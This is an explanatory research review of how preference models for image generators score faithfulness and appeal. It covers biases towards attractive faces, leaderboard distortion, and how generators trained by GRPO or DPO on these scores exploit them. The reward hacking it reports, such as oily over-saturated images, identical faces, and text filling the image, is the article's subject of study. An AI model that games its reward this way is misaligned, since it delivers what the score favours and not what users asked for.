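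A model's strong preference for attractive faces also isn't enough to predict how it will score images when the prompt asks for the opposite. PickScore had the second-highest correlation with attractiveness here, yet it was the best of the preference models on Guo and colleagues' prompts. HPSv3 had a lower correlation and was the worst. The two studies used different images, so their rankings needn't match, but a model can evidently favour attractive faces when the prompt leaves the choice open and still favour the faithful image for many prompts that ask for something else.

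### Steering away from an unattractive face

Mannering and colleagues tested that conflict directly with the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". They used a method called ReNO, which leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts only the random noise from which an image starts. At each step, ReNO changes the noise in the direction that raises a chosen score. Apart from a term that keeps the noise within normal limits, it looks for

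ε* = arg max R(G(ε, p), p)

where ε is the noise, p is the prompt, G is the generator and R is the preference model. Abdel Magid and colleagues give this formula in their own audit, which used the same method. The prompt appears twice because both the generator and the preference model receive it. When p asks for an unattractive face, a score that measured faithfulness should therefore fall as the face becomes more attractive. This makes the steering experiment a test of faithfulness, unlike the experiments with neutral captions.

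The team steered 5,000 images from each generator for 20 steps, using HPSv2.1 as the score. A separate classifier rated how attractive the faces were, from 0 to 1:

| Generator | Attractiveness before | Attractiveness after | HPSv2.1 before | HPSv2.1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.284 | 0.348 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.282 | 0.309 |

Before steering, PixArt-α's images followed the prompt. Steering made the faces far more attractive, so the images no longer showed what the prompt asked for, yet HPSv2.1's average score rose by about seven times the original spread between images. The change was smaller for SDXL-Turbo, whose faces were only moderately unattractive at the start.

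In a longer, 50-step run, the team also tried "a photo of a face" and "a photo of an attractive face". Attractiveness rose for all three prompts. According to an age and gender classifier, 61 of the 300 faces changed from male to female and only 3 from female to male, and nearly all that changed age group became younger. With the neutral prompt, these changes don't break any instruction, but they narrow the range of faces a user will see.

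One weakness of the experiment is that HPSv2.1 may not have processed the word "unattractive" correctly. PixArt-α evidently did, but HPSv2.1 uses its own text encoder. If that encoder represents "unattractive face" much like "attractive face", this could explain the result as well as a bias towards attractive images could. The score would still be a poor guide to faithfulness, but the remedy would be different. HPSv2.1 was fine-tuned from CLIP, so steering the same images with CLIP would have helped to separate the two explanations, but Mannering and colleagues don't report such a run.

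Abdel Magid and colleagues' audit shows why that control matters. When they steered images with CLIP, a classifier judged that more than 26% of the women had become men, so steering can change people in unrequested ways even without a preference model. Among the preference models, PickScore raised the share of sexualised images by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, on everyday prompts such as one for a Black woman holding a cellphone. A classifier labelled more than 80% of images of Black people as White after they were steered with HPS or ImageReward. The prompts in the race test didn't mention race, so the results reveal a bias in the scores but don't directly test faithfulness.

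Steering searches for high scores, so it should expose HPSv2.1's fault more often than a choice between two ordinary images would. Mannering and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 and a face generator on PickScore, and predicted attractiveness tended to rise over three rounds of training in both. The prompts hadn't asked for unattractive faces, so this too shows a preference for attractive faces, not for images that break the prompt.

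### How far to trust an attractiveness classifier

Most of these results depend on an automatic classifier. Mannering and colleagues trained theirs on labels from CelebA and SCUT-FBP5500, and it matched CelebA's attractive-or-not label 81% of the time. The training labels come from particular groups of people judging real photographs, and the classifier may be less reliable on generated faces.

In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) compared three automatic measures of attractiveness with ratings from 550 US adults and found correlations of only 0.48 to 0.61. Two of the measures came from models trained on SCUT-FBP5500 and CelebA, the same sources that Mannering and colleagues used. The automatic measures also showed the gap between generated faces and photographs shrinking from version 6 to version 8 of Midjourney, while the human ratings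 showed it growing.

A classifier like this could easily get a small difference wrong, but PixArt-α's jump from 0.15 to 0.87 is much larger, and the paper's sample images show the same change, so the direction is probably right. The size of the change is less certain, because a score of 0.87 doesn't necessarily mean that people would find the faces nearly as attractive as possible.

### Leaderboards and corrected scores

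If people favour attractive faces, a generator could climb a leaderboard by making them. Leaderboards such as Arena show users two images made from the same prompt and turn their votes into Elo ratings. Mannering and colleagues simulated this with the rankings from their user study. They entered the less attractive photographs as one competitor and the more attractive generated faces as the other, then ran 10,000 tournaments.

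The generated faces finished about 124 Elo points ahead, which corresponds to winning about 67% of the time. When the team reversed the selection, the photographs led by only 12 points. The average gap in attractiveness was 34 points in the first simulation and 10 in the second, so the two weren't symmetrical. Both used faces selected from the same 47 people to differ in attractiveness, so they show that a leaderboard could be distorted but not how distorted real ones are. Many prompts on a real leaderboard don't involve a face.

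Real generators do seem to differ in the way this would require. Alvero and colleagues had people rate faces that 23 generators produced from prompts that never mentioned attractiveness. Raters found every generator's faces more attractive than photographs, by 0.34 to 2.06 points on a seven-point scale. Preference training need not be the cause, because generators also differ in their training images and in how developers filter them.

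Mannering and colleagues also tried to remove the bias from the scores. Their corrected score is

Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁

where S is the original score, A is the classifier's attractiveness rating, and β₀ and β₁ are numbers fitted to the data. The fitting keeps Ŝ close to S while reducing the mutual information between Ŝ and A, which measures how much one tells you about the other. In effect, the correction subtracts a fixed amount for each unit of attractiveness.

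They fitted the correction on 1,000 faces from each of five generators and tested it on another 9,000. Before the correction, the scores of four preference models correlated with attractiveness at between 0.07 and 0.35. Afterwards, no correlation was above 0.11. For HPSv3's scores of Stable Diffusion 3.5 faces, for example, the correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.09.

The correction can remove only what the classifier detects, and it doesn't make a score more faithful. The team designed it for prompts that don't mention attractiveness. For "a photo of an unattractive face", a perfectly corrected score would not depend on how attractive the face was, though it should be higher for an unattractive face. For "a photo of an attractive face", the correction would lower the score of an image for matching the prompt.

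## What happens when an image generator is trained to raise these scores?

Steering images towards a high HPSv2.1 score produced attractive faces even when the prompt asked for unattractive ones. Training on such a score goes further because it changes the generator, which affects every image it makes afterwards. A bias that hardly matters in one comparison can build up over thousands of updates towards higher scores.

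Choosing images by a score that favours appeal can also improve faithfulness if the two qualities vary independently. Suppose, for example, that a preference model scores images as 0.3 × faithfulness + 0.7 × appeal, and that among the images made for a prompt, the two qualities are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring of a hundred images is then on average 2.3 points above the generator's mean for appeal and 1.0 above it for faithfulness.

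Faithfulness falls only if its correlation with appeal, ρ, is below about −0.43. Below that value, the covariance between faithfulness and the score, 0.3 + 0.7ρ, is negative. If ρ is −0.6, the higher-scoring of two images is on average 0.12 points less faithful than the generator's mean, and the highest-scoring of a hundred is on average 0.53 points less faithful.

Training can probably make an error-prone generator's images both more faithful to the prompt and more appealing, since a malformed cup is ugly and hard to recognise as a cup. Once the easy mistakes are gone, the remaining ways to raise the score may improve one quality but worsen the other. Training on the same score could therefore make a weak generator more faithful and a strong one less faithful.

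### Picking the best of a hundred images

Choosing the highest-scoring image from a batch is the mildest form of optimisation because it leaves the generator unchanged. Kirstain and colleagues tested this on 100 prompts from Pick-a-Pic's test set, using Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion. For each prompt, they generated 100 images by combining five starting noises with 20 wordings, some of which added phrases such as "award-winning". Raters preferred the image with the highest PickScore to an ordinary image from the original prompt in 71.4% of cases.

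The team asked these raters only which image they preferred, so the result doesn't show whether the selected images were more faithful, more attractive or freer of artifacts. The added phrases don't explain the preference for the selected images, because the phrases seem to have made images worse on average. PickScore's selection beat a random image from the same hundred 82.0% of the time, which under the Bradley–Terry model means that people would prefer the ordinary image to the random one about 65% of the time.

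Kirstain and colleagues looked through some examples and concluded that PickScore typically selects images that are both more attractive and better matched to the prompt. In an automatic check, PickScore's selection had a higher aesthetic score than CLIP's for 68.5% of prompts, and a higher CLIP score than the aesthetic predictor's for 90.5%. But PickScore could easily do better in these comparisons, because CLIP doesn't select for looks and the aesthetic predictor doesn't receive the prompt. Comparing the selected image's faithfulness with that of the ordinary image would have been more informative.

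### Tuning Stable Diffusion on HPS

Wu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on existing images that HPS v1 had sorted into good and bad. The best of four images for a prompt counted as good only if HPS gave it more than a 50% chance of being the preferred image. The team trained a small set of added weights for 10,000 steps on a mix that included 37,572 high-scoring and 21,108 low-scoring images. The generator never received scores for its own images, so it had little opportunity to learn to exploit faults in HPS.

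For the evaluation, five people read each of 100 prompts from DiffusionDB and compared an image from the tuned generator with one from the original. Wu and colleagues asked them which image better satisfied the prompt writer's intention. The tuned generator won the majority of votes for 72 of the prompts. (The paper says "more than 3 votes", but the two generators' shares add up to 100%, so it presumably means at least three.)

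Asking which image the prompt's writer intended is closer to measuring faithfulness than asking which image someone prefers. But many DiffusionDB prompts include style words meant to produce a polished picture, so a judge could reasonably choose the better-looking image as the intended one. Wu and colleagues also saw the most improvement where the original image had obvious artifacts, which suggests that much of the gain was in plausibility.

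HPS may not account for all of the improvement. The training data also included about 200,000 real images that an aesthetic predictor had rated highly. The team added them to keep the generator stable. They also trained a version on these images alone and published samples from it, but the five judges compared only the fully tuned generator with the original.

### Training on preferred and rejected images

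Diffusion-DPO applies direct preference optimization to generators like Stable Diffusion, which learn by predicting the noise that training adds to an image. The method adds noise to the preferred and the rejected image in each pair and calculates how much the prediction error for each has changed since training began. With Δ for that change, the loss is

L = −log σ(k[Δ(rejected) − Δ(preferred)])

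where k is a scaling factor and σ is the function that turns a number into a probability. The loss falls when the generator gets better at reconstructing the preferred image relative to the rejected one.

Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, tested an "online" version of this method, in which the generator makes new images during training. The generator made eight images for each Pick-a-Pic prompt. PickScore, HPS v2, ImageReward, CLIP and an aesthetic predictor each ranked them, and the images with the best and worst average ranks formed a training pair. Hu and colleagues also tested a public version of SD 1.5 tuned with another method, SPIN, and their own method, Diff.-NPO, which measures progress partly against the generator's previous version.

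They then compared each tuned generator with its original on three sets of prompts. The table shows how often the tuned generator's image had the higher score, averaged over the three sets:

| Generator | Method | Higher CLIP score | Higher aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | Online Diffusion-DPO | 59% | 74% |
| SD 1.5 | Diff.-NPO | 58% | 79% |
| SD 1.5 | SPIN | 43% | 85% |
| SDXL | Online Diffusion-DPO | 52% | 71% |
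| SDXL | Diff.-NPO | 51% | 78% |

The images' visual appeal improved much more than their match with the prompt. The older SD 1.5 gained on both measures with the first two methods, while the stronger SDXL gained almost nothing on CLIP. SPIN had the largest aesthetic gain and was the only method that made the CLIP score fall more often than it rose. On the Parti-Prompts set, SDXL's average CLIP score rose slightly under both methods, although its images scored lower than the originals more than half the time. A few large improvements must have outweighed many small losses.

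CLIP is a poor measure of faithfulness, so these figures are only a rough guide. CLIP was also one of the five models used to choose the training pairs for Diffusion-DPO and Diff.-NPO, so training directly rewarded a better CLIP match. This makes SDXL's flat result more notable, because training still mainly improved how its images looked.

### Reinforcement learning on a preference score

Reinforcement learning usually applies more pressure, since the generator keeps making new images and keeps receiving scores for them. Many recent experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The generator makes a group of images for one prompt, and each image receives an "advantage":

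A = (its score − the group's average score) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes images with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Advantages are based only on comparisons between images for the same prompt, which suits preference models. But dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. Two images with scores of 20.0 and 20.1 get the same advantages, −1 and +1, as two images with scores of 15 and 25. If every image in a group shows the right objects, a slight preference for glossy lighting can therefore affect training as much as a missing teapot would in another group.

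To measure how this training affects faithfulness, researchers need a test that the generator was not trained to pass. GenEval is one of the most common. According to *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards* (2026), GenEval detects the objects in an image, along with their colours and positions, and uses fixed rules to compare the results with the prompt. That paper scores counting as 1 − |N_gen − N_ref| / N_ref, where N_gen is the number of objects in the image and N_ref is the number requested. An image with three cups would score 0.5 if the prompt requested two. GenEval doesn't score aesthetic appeal, but a detector may miss a badly drawn cup, so removing artifacts could also raise the score.

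Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the much stronger FLUX on HPSv2.1. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore. Their GenEval results were:

| Generator | Reward | GenEval before | GenEval after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | HPSv2.1 | 0.421 | 0.521 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 0.421 | 0.522 |
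| FLUX | HPSv2.1 | 0.659 | 0.561 |
| FLUX | HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 0.659 | 0.687 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | PickScore | 0.63 | 0.67 |

Training with the same preference model made Stable Diffusion 1.4, the weaker generator, more faithful to the prompt and FLUX, the stronger one, less faithful. This would make sense if Stable Diffusion 1.4 could still raise its score by fixing obvious mistakes, while FLUX had to trade faithfulness for looks. The amount of optimisation doesn't explain the difference, because the HPSv2.1 score rose more for Stable Diffusion 1.4 (by 0.126) than for FLUX (by 0.068). However, the generators also differ in design, and two generators are too few to establish a general rule.

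Training a fairly strong generator to raise its PickScore made it slightly more faithful to the prompt, so the choice of preference model probably matters too. When prompts asked for deliberately unattractive pictures, PickScore was the best of the preference models and HPSv2.1 was one of the worst.

Xue and colleagues describe images from generators trained only on HPSv2.1 as unnatural and "oily". *Fine-Grained GRPO for Precise Preference Alignment in Flow Models* (2025) repeats their warning that biases in HPSv2.1's training data make it easy to exploit, and its main experiments add CLIP for that reason. Xue and colleagues combined the two scores by calculating a separate advantage for each and adding the advantages. FLUX's GenEval score then rose slightly instead of falling. But GenEval covers only part of faithfulness, and DanceFlux, a version of FLUX trained on the same two scores, was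 much worse than ordinary FLUX at producing unattractive qualities when a prompt asked for them. A generator can therefore improve at objects and colours while getting worse at following requests about mood or style.

### Higher scores and identical faces

A model can also improve on these tests and still produce flawed images. After Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was trained on PickScore, its GenEval score rose, and its text-rendering score rose from 0.58 to 0.64. But Wang and colleagues found that it generated nearly identical faces from different starting noise, and bodies with distorted proportions.

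Their main check on image quality didn't detect either problem. The average of the HPS v2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward scores, measured relative to the original generator, rose by 16%. All three models were trained on human preferences, as PickScore was, so they may miss the same flaws. They also score one image at a time, so they can't detect that a generator keeps producing the same face. The distorted bodies are less surprising given that PickScore's correlation with plausibility on RichHF-18K is near zero.

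The training method contributed to the damage. GRPO limits how much one update can change an image's probability by capping the ratio of its new probability to its old one. That ratio should centre on 1, but in these generators it tends to fall slightly below, so high-scoring images rarely reach the cap. Wang and colleagues corrected the ratio and balanced the updates across the steps of image generation. The generator then reached a slightly higher PickScore (23.3 instead of 23.1) and a GenEval score of 0.70. In the published examples, its faces were more varied and its bodies more realistic. They say their method can't remove reward hacking caused by flaws in the reward model itself.

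Another safeguard is a KL constraint, which penalizes the generator for moving too far from its original version. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) reports that this penalty effectively prevents the reward from rising while image quality or diversity falls. Xue and colleagues noticed little difference without the penalty and left it out. Wang and colleagues also left it out. The faults in these experiments therefore show what can happen when training has few restraints, and may be worse than a cautious developer would see.

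### Generators exploit rewards for following the prompt too

If preference scores push generators towards polish, an obvious remedy is to reward faithfulness instead. Hong and colleagues compared both approaches on Janus-Pro, which can interpret images as well as generate them, in versions with about one billion and seven billion parameters. They trained it with four rewards:

- HPS v2, as a measure of human preference.
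- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present.
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.
- HPS v2 and Grounding DINO together.

Training lasted about 3,000 steps. The team plotted only the first 1,200 for HPS v2 because the smaller generator's results began to collapse soon afterwards.

Using HPS v2 as the reward led to vivid, over-saturated colours, and during training the smaller generator got worse at including the right objects and matching the prompt. Grounding DINO and ORM led to simple scenes with an object in the centre, which are easy to check but less varied and less realistic. Adding Grounding DINO to HPS v2 made training more stable, but the colours were still over-saturated. All four rewards also produced structural artifacts, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human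 body merged with a bear's head.

GPT-4o then scored the generators on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some general knowledge. For "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival", for example, the image should show mooncakes. Consistency in the table below means faithfulness to the prompt, and higher is better for every score:

| Reward | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
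|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS v2 | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.506 | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
| HPS v2 and Grounding DINO | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |

HPS v2 training made the larger generator's images more attractive but less faithful and less realistic, while it raised all three scores for the smaller one. The two generators belong to the same family, and the contrast between them resembles the one between FLUX and Stable Diffusion 1.4. The results were similar on a second benchmark, LMM4LMM, where HPS v2 training lowered the larger generator's match with the prompt from 0.542 to 0.521 and left the smaller one's almost unchanged (0.506 to 0.507).

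The other rewards did better on WISE than Hong and colleagues' description suggests. ORM raised all three scores for both generators, as did HPS v2 combined with Grounding DINO. Only Grounding DINO alone lowered the larger generator's realism score. GPT-4o may have missed many of the artifacts, but the table doesn't support the idea that every reward made the images worse overall.

Wang and colleagues found clearer damage when they used faithfulness tests as rewards. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval raised its GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.94 but lowered its average PickScore from 21.5 to 20.4 and its HPS v2 score from 0.293 to 0.236. PickScore and HPS v2 are preference models with the biases already described, but the published images also show a collapse in quality. When the team trained FLUX on rewards of this kind, its images developed horizontal and vertical stripes.

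Training on text rendering also reduced other kinds of faithfulness to the prompt. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's text score rose from 0.58 to 0.94, while its GenEval score fell from 0.63 to 0.52. In the example images, lettering took up more and more of the picture until little else from the prompt remained. Given a prompt for a café with a sign reading "fresh tea", a generator could get a perfect text score by producing only those two words.

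### Asking a model about artifacts

Hong and colleagues suspected that the rewards they had tested were blind to artifacts, so they collected 202 pairs of images. In each pair, both images came from the same prompt, but only one contained an artifact. A reward earned one point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie:

| Reward | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
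|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPS v2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |

HPS v2 was little better than chance at scoring the clean image above the flawed one. The aesthetic predictor gave the flawed image the higher score more often than the clean one. Grounding DINO and ORM rarely scored the flawed image higher, but they usually gave both images the same score. An object detector can find a handbag whether or not it has an impossible handle, so a generator trained on the detector's score isn't rewarded for fixing the handle.

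Their solution, ArtifactReward, uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model. It receives an image and an instruction to report whether the image contains artifacts. The reward is based on the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no":

R = p_no / (p_no + p_yes)

If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.6 and "yes" 0.2, the reward is 0.75. The instruction began as a single short question. An automatic procedure then tested it on labelled images, used the mistakes to suggest better wordings, and kept the most accurate ones. The final version mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and excludes deliberate artistic styles and surreal elements.

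ArtifactReward was right on 80% of the pairs. Hong and colleagues optimised the instruction with only about 200 labelled images. If any of those images were also in the test, the 80% would be too high.

The team then added ArtifactReward to each of the original rewards and trained the generators again. For the seven-billion-parameter generator, the WISE scores changed as follows:

| Original reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics |
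|---|---|---|---|
| HPS v2 | 0.416 → 0.426 | 0.475 → 0.661 | 0.653 → 0.582 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.445 → 0.447 | 0.517 → 0.630 | 0.544 → 0.547 |
| ORM | 0.442 → 0.467 | 0.580 → 0.636 | 0.598 → 0.584 |
| HPS v2 and Grounding DINO | 0.478 → 0.478 | 0.570 → 0.647 | 0.676 → 0.588 |

Realism improved in every case, most for HPS v2. Aesthetic scores fell most where HPS v2 was part of the reward, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colours. Faithfulness changed much less. With HPS v2 and ArtifactReward together, consistency was still below the original generator's 0.434. The LMM4LMM match score was also lower, at 0.528 compared with 0.542 before any training. Removing artifacts therefore didn't fully restore the faithfulness lost by training on HPS v2.

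The optimised instruction covers only the image and doesn't include the user's prompt, so a flawless blue teapot should score well even if the prompt asked for a red one. The instruction also tells the model to ignore intentional surreal elements, but without the prompt the model can't check whether a second spout on the teapot was intentional.

The T2I-R1 training method already combines rewards from HPS v2, Grounding DINO, ORM and a model that answers questions about images. Adding ArtifactReward raised the larger generator's realism from 0.593 to 0.645 and its consistency from 0.466 to 0.495, but its aesthetics fell from 0.673 to 0.600.

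Hong and colleagues also report large gains on EvalAlign, a benchmark of "faithfulness", defined as how closely an image matches reality or the intended meaning. The larger generator scored 0.869 originally, 0.854 after training on HPS v2 alone, and 1.068 after training on HPS v2 with ArtifactReward. But AI models produced the scores on all three benchmarks. If those models detect and miss the same artifacts as Qwen2.5-VL, their scores would overstate the improvement a person would see.

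## Where do separate ratings fall short?

Adding a separate score for artifacts made images more realistic but did little to improve their faithfulness to the prompt, which is a reason to measure each quality separately. Separate ratings help only if raters can distinguish the qualities, and their instructions often make that difficult because different datasets count the same fault under different scales.

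### Scales that overlap

The same flaw can lower different ratings in different datasets. RichHF-18K's annotators count excessive blur as an artifact, so it lowers the plausibility score. In *LMM4LMM* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, blur lowers "perceptual quality", a score that also covers aesthetic appeal.

Datasets also differ in which scale includes beauty. ImageReward's top grade for fidelity requires a picture to be "beautiful" as well as free of errors. In *AGHI-QA* (2025), a dataset of generated pictures of people, 23 raters used one slider for the match with the prompt and another for perceptual quality, which covered the naturalness of the body, technical distortion and aesthetics. A beautiful portrait of someone with a six-fingered hand could therefore get the same perceptual score as a dull but anatomically correct one.

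| Dataset | Blur | Misshapen hand | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| RichHF-18K | Plausibility | Plausibility | Aesthetics |
| ImageReward | Tick box, probably also fidelity | Tick box and fidelity | Fidelity |
| MHP | Detail quality and aesthetics | Detail quality | Aesthetics |
| *AGHI-QA* | Perceptual quality | Perceptual quality | Perceptual quality |

A scale that covers several qualities has to weigh them against each other. *Q-Eval-100K* (2025) instructs a model rating visual quality to identify distortions and attractive features, then "balance" one against the other. The instruction doesn't specify how much distortion a beautiful image may have, so the visual quality score contains the same kind of hidden trade-off as an overall choice.

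Some prompts specify beauty. One in the ImageReward paper describes a "beautiful goddess" in a white silk blouse, and another describes an "elegant" medieval king. If the goddess looks plain, the image has not followed the prompt, so a rater is right to lower its alignment score because of its looks.

Words such as "8k" and "highly detailed" cause a similar problem. Xu and colleagues trained a classifier to find these words in ImageReward's prompts. Prompts with a larger share of them generally had higher average scores for alignment, fidelity and overall quality. The words may have helped the generator make better images. But a rater can check "highly detailed" only by judging the image's quality, so the alignment score may partly measure quality a second time. Most of the prompts contained no such words, which limits how much these words can explain.

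Judgements of appeal can depend on the prompt too. Zhang and colleagues designed MPS to focus on the prompt's words about light, colour and style when it scores aesthetics. So if someone asks for a pink suit, the word "pink" can affect both the aesthetic and alignment scores.

*Imagen 3* (2024), Google's report on its image generator, describes a simple way to prevent this. Raters compared two images for visual appeal without seeing the prompt, so they could not mark an image down for showing the wrong thing. This method can't be reversed for faithfulness, because raters have to see the image to judge whether it matches the prompt.

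### Do the scores move together?

If raters confuse two qualities, their scores for those qualities should be correlated. But a correlation can also arise when raters judge perfectly.

Suppose that faithfulness F and appeal A are unrelated, each with a standard deviation of one point, and that raters unconsciously add half a point of alignment for every point of appeal. They report F + 0.5A, which has a correlation with appeal of

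0.5 / √(1 + 0.5²) ≈ 0.45

This is a halo effect. Now suppose raters make no such mistake, but better generators produce images that are both more faithful and more attractive. If generator quality accounts for 45% of the variance in each, the correlation is again 0.45.

The two cases have different consequences for a model trained on the alignment scores. With a halo effect, if the prompt asks for a red teapot, the prettier of two blue ones gets a higher score, although both are equally wrong. In the other case, the scores are correct. Researchers could tell the cases apart by making an image more attractive without changing its contents, for example with better lighting, and checking whether its alignment score rises.

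The published evidence is less direct. Liang and colleagues do not report how strongly RichHF-18K's four scores correlate. Zhang and colleagues write that "not all preferences are strongly correlated" in MHP, but they infer this from how well models predict each kind of judgement. *Quality Assessment for AI Generated Images with Instruction Tuning* (2024) also concludes that quality, authenticity and match with the prompt reflect different aspects of preference.

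The accuracies that Zhang and colleagues published allow a rough estimate of how often alignment and aesthetic choices differ in MHP, whose annotators judged the same pairs of images on every quality. CLIP matched 82.7% of their alignment choices and 68.1% of their aesthetic choices. That gap is possible only if the two sets of choices differ on at least 14.5% of pairs.

They also agree more often than chance. The aesthetic predictor, which does not receive the prompt, matched 82.9% of the aesthetic choices and 69.4% of the alignment choices. Suppose it matches alignment choices only because these tend to coincide with aesthetic ones. If q is the share of pairs on which the two human choices agree, then

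0.829q + 0.171(1 − q) = 0.694

and q is about 79%. The same calculation from CLIP's figures gives 78%. Repeating it for detail quality, which is roughly plausibility, gives lower agreement:

| Human choices in MHP | Differ on at least | Estimated agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics and alignment | 14.5% | 78–79% |
| Alignment and detail quality | 21.0% | 68% |
| Aesthetics and detail quality | 22.5% | 66% |

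If the two choices were unrelated, they would agree on 50% of pairs. These estimates do not account for ties. The table they come from may also contain an error, since its figures for HPS and HPS v2 are almost identical in every column.

Even if the estimates are right, they don't show a halo effect. About 80% of MHP's pairs compare different generators, and the test set includes weak ones such as LAFITE and VQGAN+CLIP. The weak generators' images probably lost on both looks and faithfulness because they were worse in both respects.

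In RichHF-18K the link seems weaker. The ResNet-50 that Liang and colleagues trained without access to the prompts had a correlation of 0.49 with plausibility scores but only 0.12 with alignment scores. If annotators' alignment scores had closely followed plausibility, the network could have predicted alignment by detecting artifacts. Its correlation with alignment would then have been about 0.49 times the correlation between the two human scores, which suggests that the human scores have a correlation of at most about 0.25. The same reasoning gives at most about 0.33 for alignment and aesthetics. Both figures assume that the flaws this network detects are typical of those that influence annotators' scores.

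Several factors could explain the difference from MHP. RichHF-18K's images come mostly from versions of Stable Diffusion, so they probably vary less in general quality. Its alignment scores also vary with the difficulty of the prompts, which has little to do with how the images look. And the annotators marked errors before scoring the images, which may have kept a good first impression from influencing every score.

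The ImageReward data contain two hints that alignment and image quality ratings are linked. Average alignment, fidelity and overall scores followed roughly the same pattern across twelve categories of prompt. Abstract prompts generally scored lowest, though prompts about people had the lowest fidelity score. Some kinds of prompt may be hard for a generator in every way. Xu and colleagues also looked at the images that each automatic score ranked last. Those ranked last by the aesthetic predictor had lower human scores than those ranked last by CLIP, apparently even for alignment. The researchers suggest that very low quality may affect people's judgement of whether an object matches the text. That could be a halo effect, but a low alignment score is also correct when the image is too poor for a rater to recognise the object.

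The best evidence of a halo effect comes from Mannering and colleagues' study of faces, in which participants tended to rank attractive faces higher even when asked to judge fidelity. Naming one quality in the instructions was evidently not enough to isolate it, though the study did not test faithfulness to a prompt. Mannering and colleagues nevertheless suggest multi-dimensional annotation as a remedy. They point out that ImageReward's annotators rated each image before ranking it, which may have focused them on quality and could explain why ImageReward favours attractive faces less than other preference models do.

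### How far three annotators agree

All three annotators gave the same score for about 25% of the images in RichHF-18K. For about 85%, their highest and lowest scores differed by at most one point on the five-point scale, which Liang and colleagues count as good agreement.

Some of this agreement would arise by chance, since most scores fall near the middle of the scale. Suppose, for illustration, that three annotators ignored the image and gave the scores 1 to 5 in 5%, 20%, 35%, 30% and 10% of cases. All three would agree exactly about 8% of the time, and their scores would be within one point of each other about 44% of the time. The real annotators agreed much more often, so their scores do reflect the images.

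A one-point difference is a quarter of the full range, and it may be as large as the real difference between two images. Averaging the three annotators' scores reduces this problem, because a one-point change by one annotator moves the final score by only a twelfth of the range.

Overall preference choices aren't clearly more reliable than separate ratings. ImageReward's annotators agreed with each other on 65.3% of pairs, and the project's researchers agreed on only 71.2%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. These percentages can't be compared directly with those for RichHF-18K, because choosing between two images is a different task from scoring one.

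When marking regions of the images, annotators chose faces and hands more often than necessary. Liang and colleagues say this is because faces and hands in Pick-a-Pic have more artifacts than other parts of the image, and because people naturally pay more attention to them. The team gave annotators frequent feedback to make them less strict and considers the remaining problem minor, but doesn't give a figure for it.

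Averaging does not fully remove these extra marks, because even one annotator's click leaves a faint patch on the heatmap. A model trained on the heatmaps may rate pictures of people as more flawed than pictures of teapots with equally serious faults. This bias would matter little when comparing two portraits, but a filter with one cut-off for all images could remove too many pictures of people.

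### Errors with no place to click

Unlike an artifact, a prompt error may have no specific location in the image. If the prompt asks for two white cups and the image has none, the cups could have gone almost anywhere on the table, and no part of the image is wrong in itself. Under RichHF-18K's guide, annotators therefore mark a missing object by clicking its name in the prompt instead of a point on the image.

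An empty misalignment heatmap therefore doesn't prove that an image is faithful. If a developer used only the heatmaps as a reward, a generator could leave out the cups without a penalty. To catch the omission, the developer also needs the marked words and the alignment score.

Other prompt errors could be marked in more than one place. If the teapot is on the wrong side of the cups, one annotator might mark the teapot, another the cups and a third nothing. Liang and colleagues suspect that this makes misalignment heatmaps noisier.

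RAHF, the model trained on these labels, is much worse at predicting misalignment heatmaps than artifact heatmaps, even though its average squared error is smaller for misalignment (0.003 compared with 0.009). Misalignment heatmaps presumably contain fewer marks, so a nearly blank prediction has a small error even if it misses most of them.

Long prompts also create a problem for alignment scores. In *Imagen 3*, raters were meant to compare images with descriptions of more than 100 words, but pilot tests showed that checking every detail was too difficult. The descriptions came from DOCCI, a collection of captioned photographs, so raters compared each generated image with the original photograph instead. They were instructed to look at the objects and their positions and to ignore style and quality. This is a good way to separate faithfulness from aesthetic appeal, but it requires an original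 photograph, and most users' prompts describe pictures that don't exist yet.

### What the prompt's writer knows

A prompt may leave out details its writer had in mind, so the writer's overall choice of image can contain information that outsiders' alignment scores lack.

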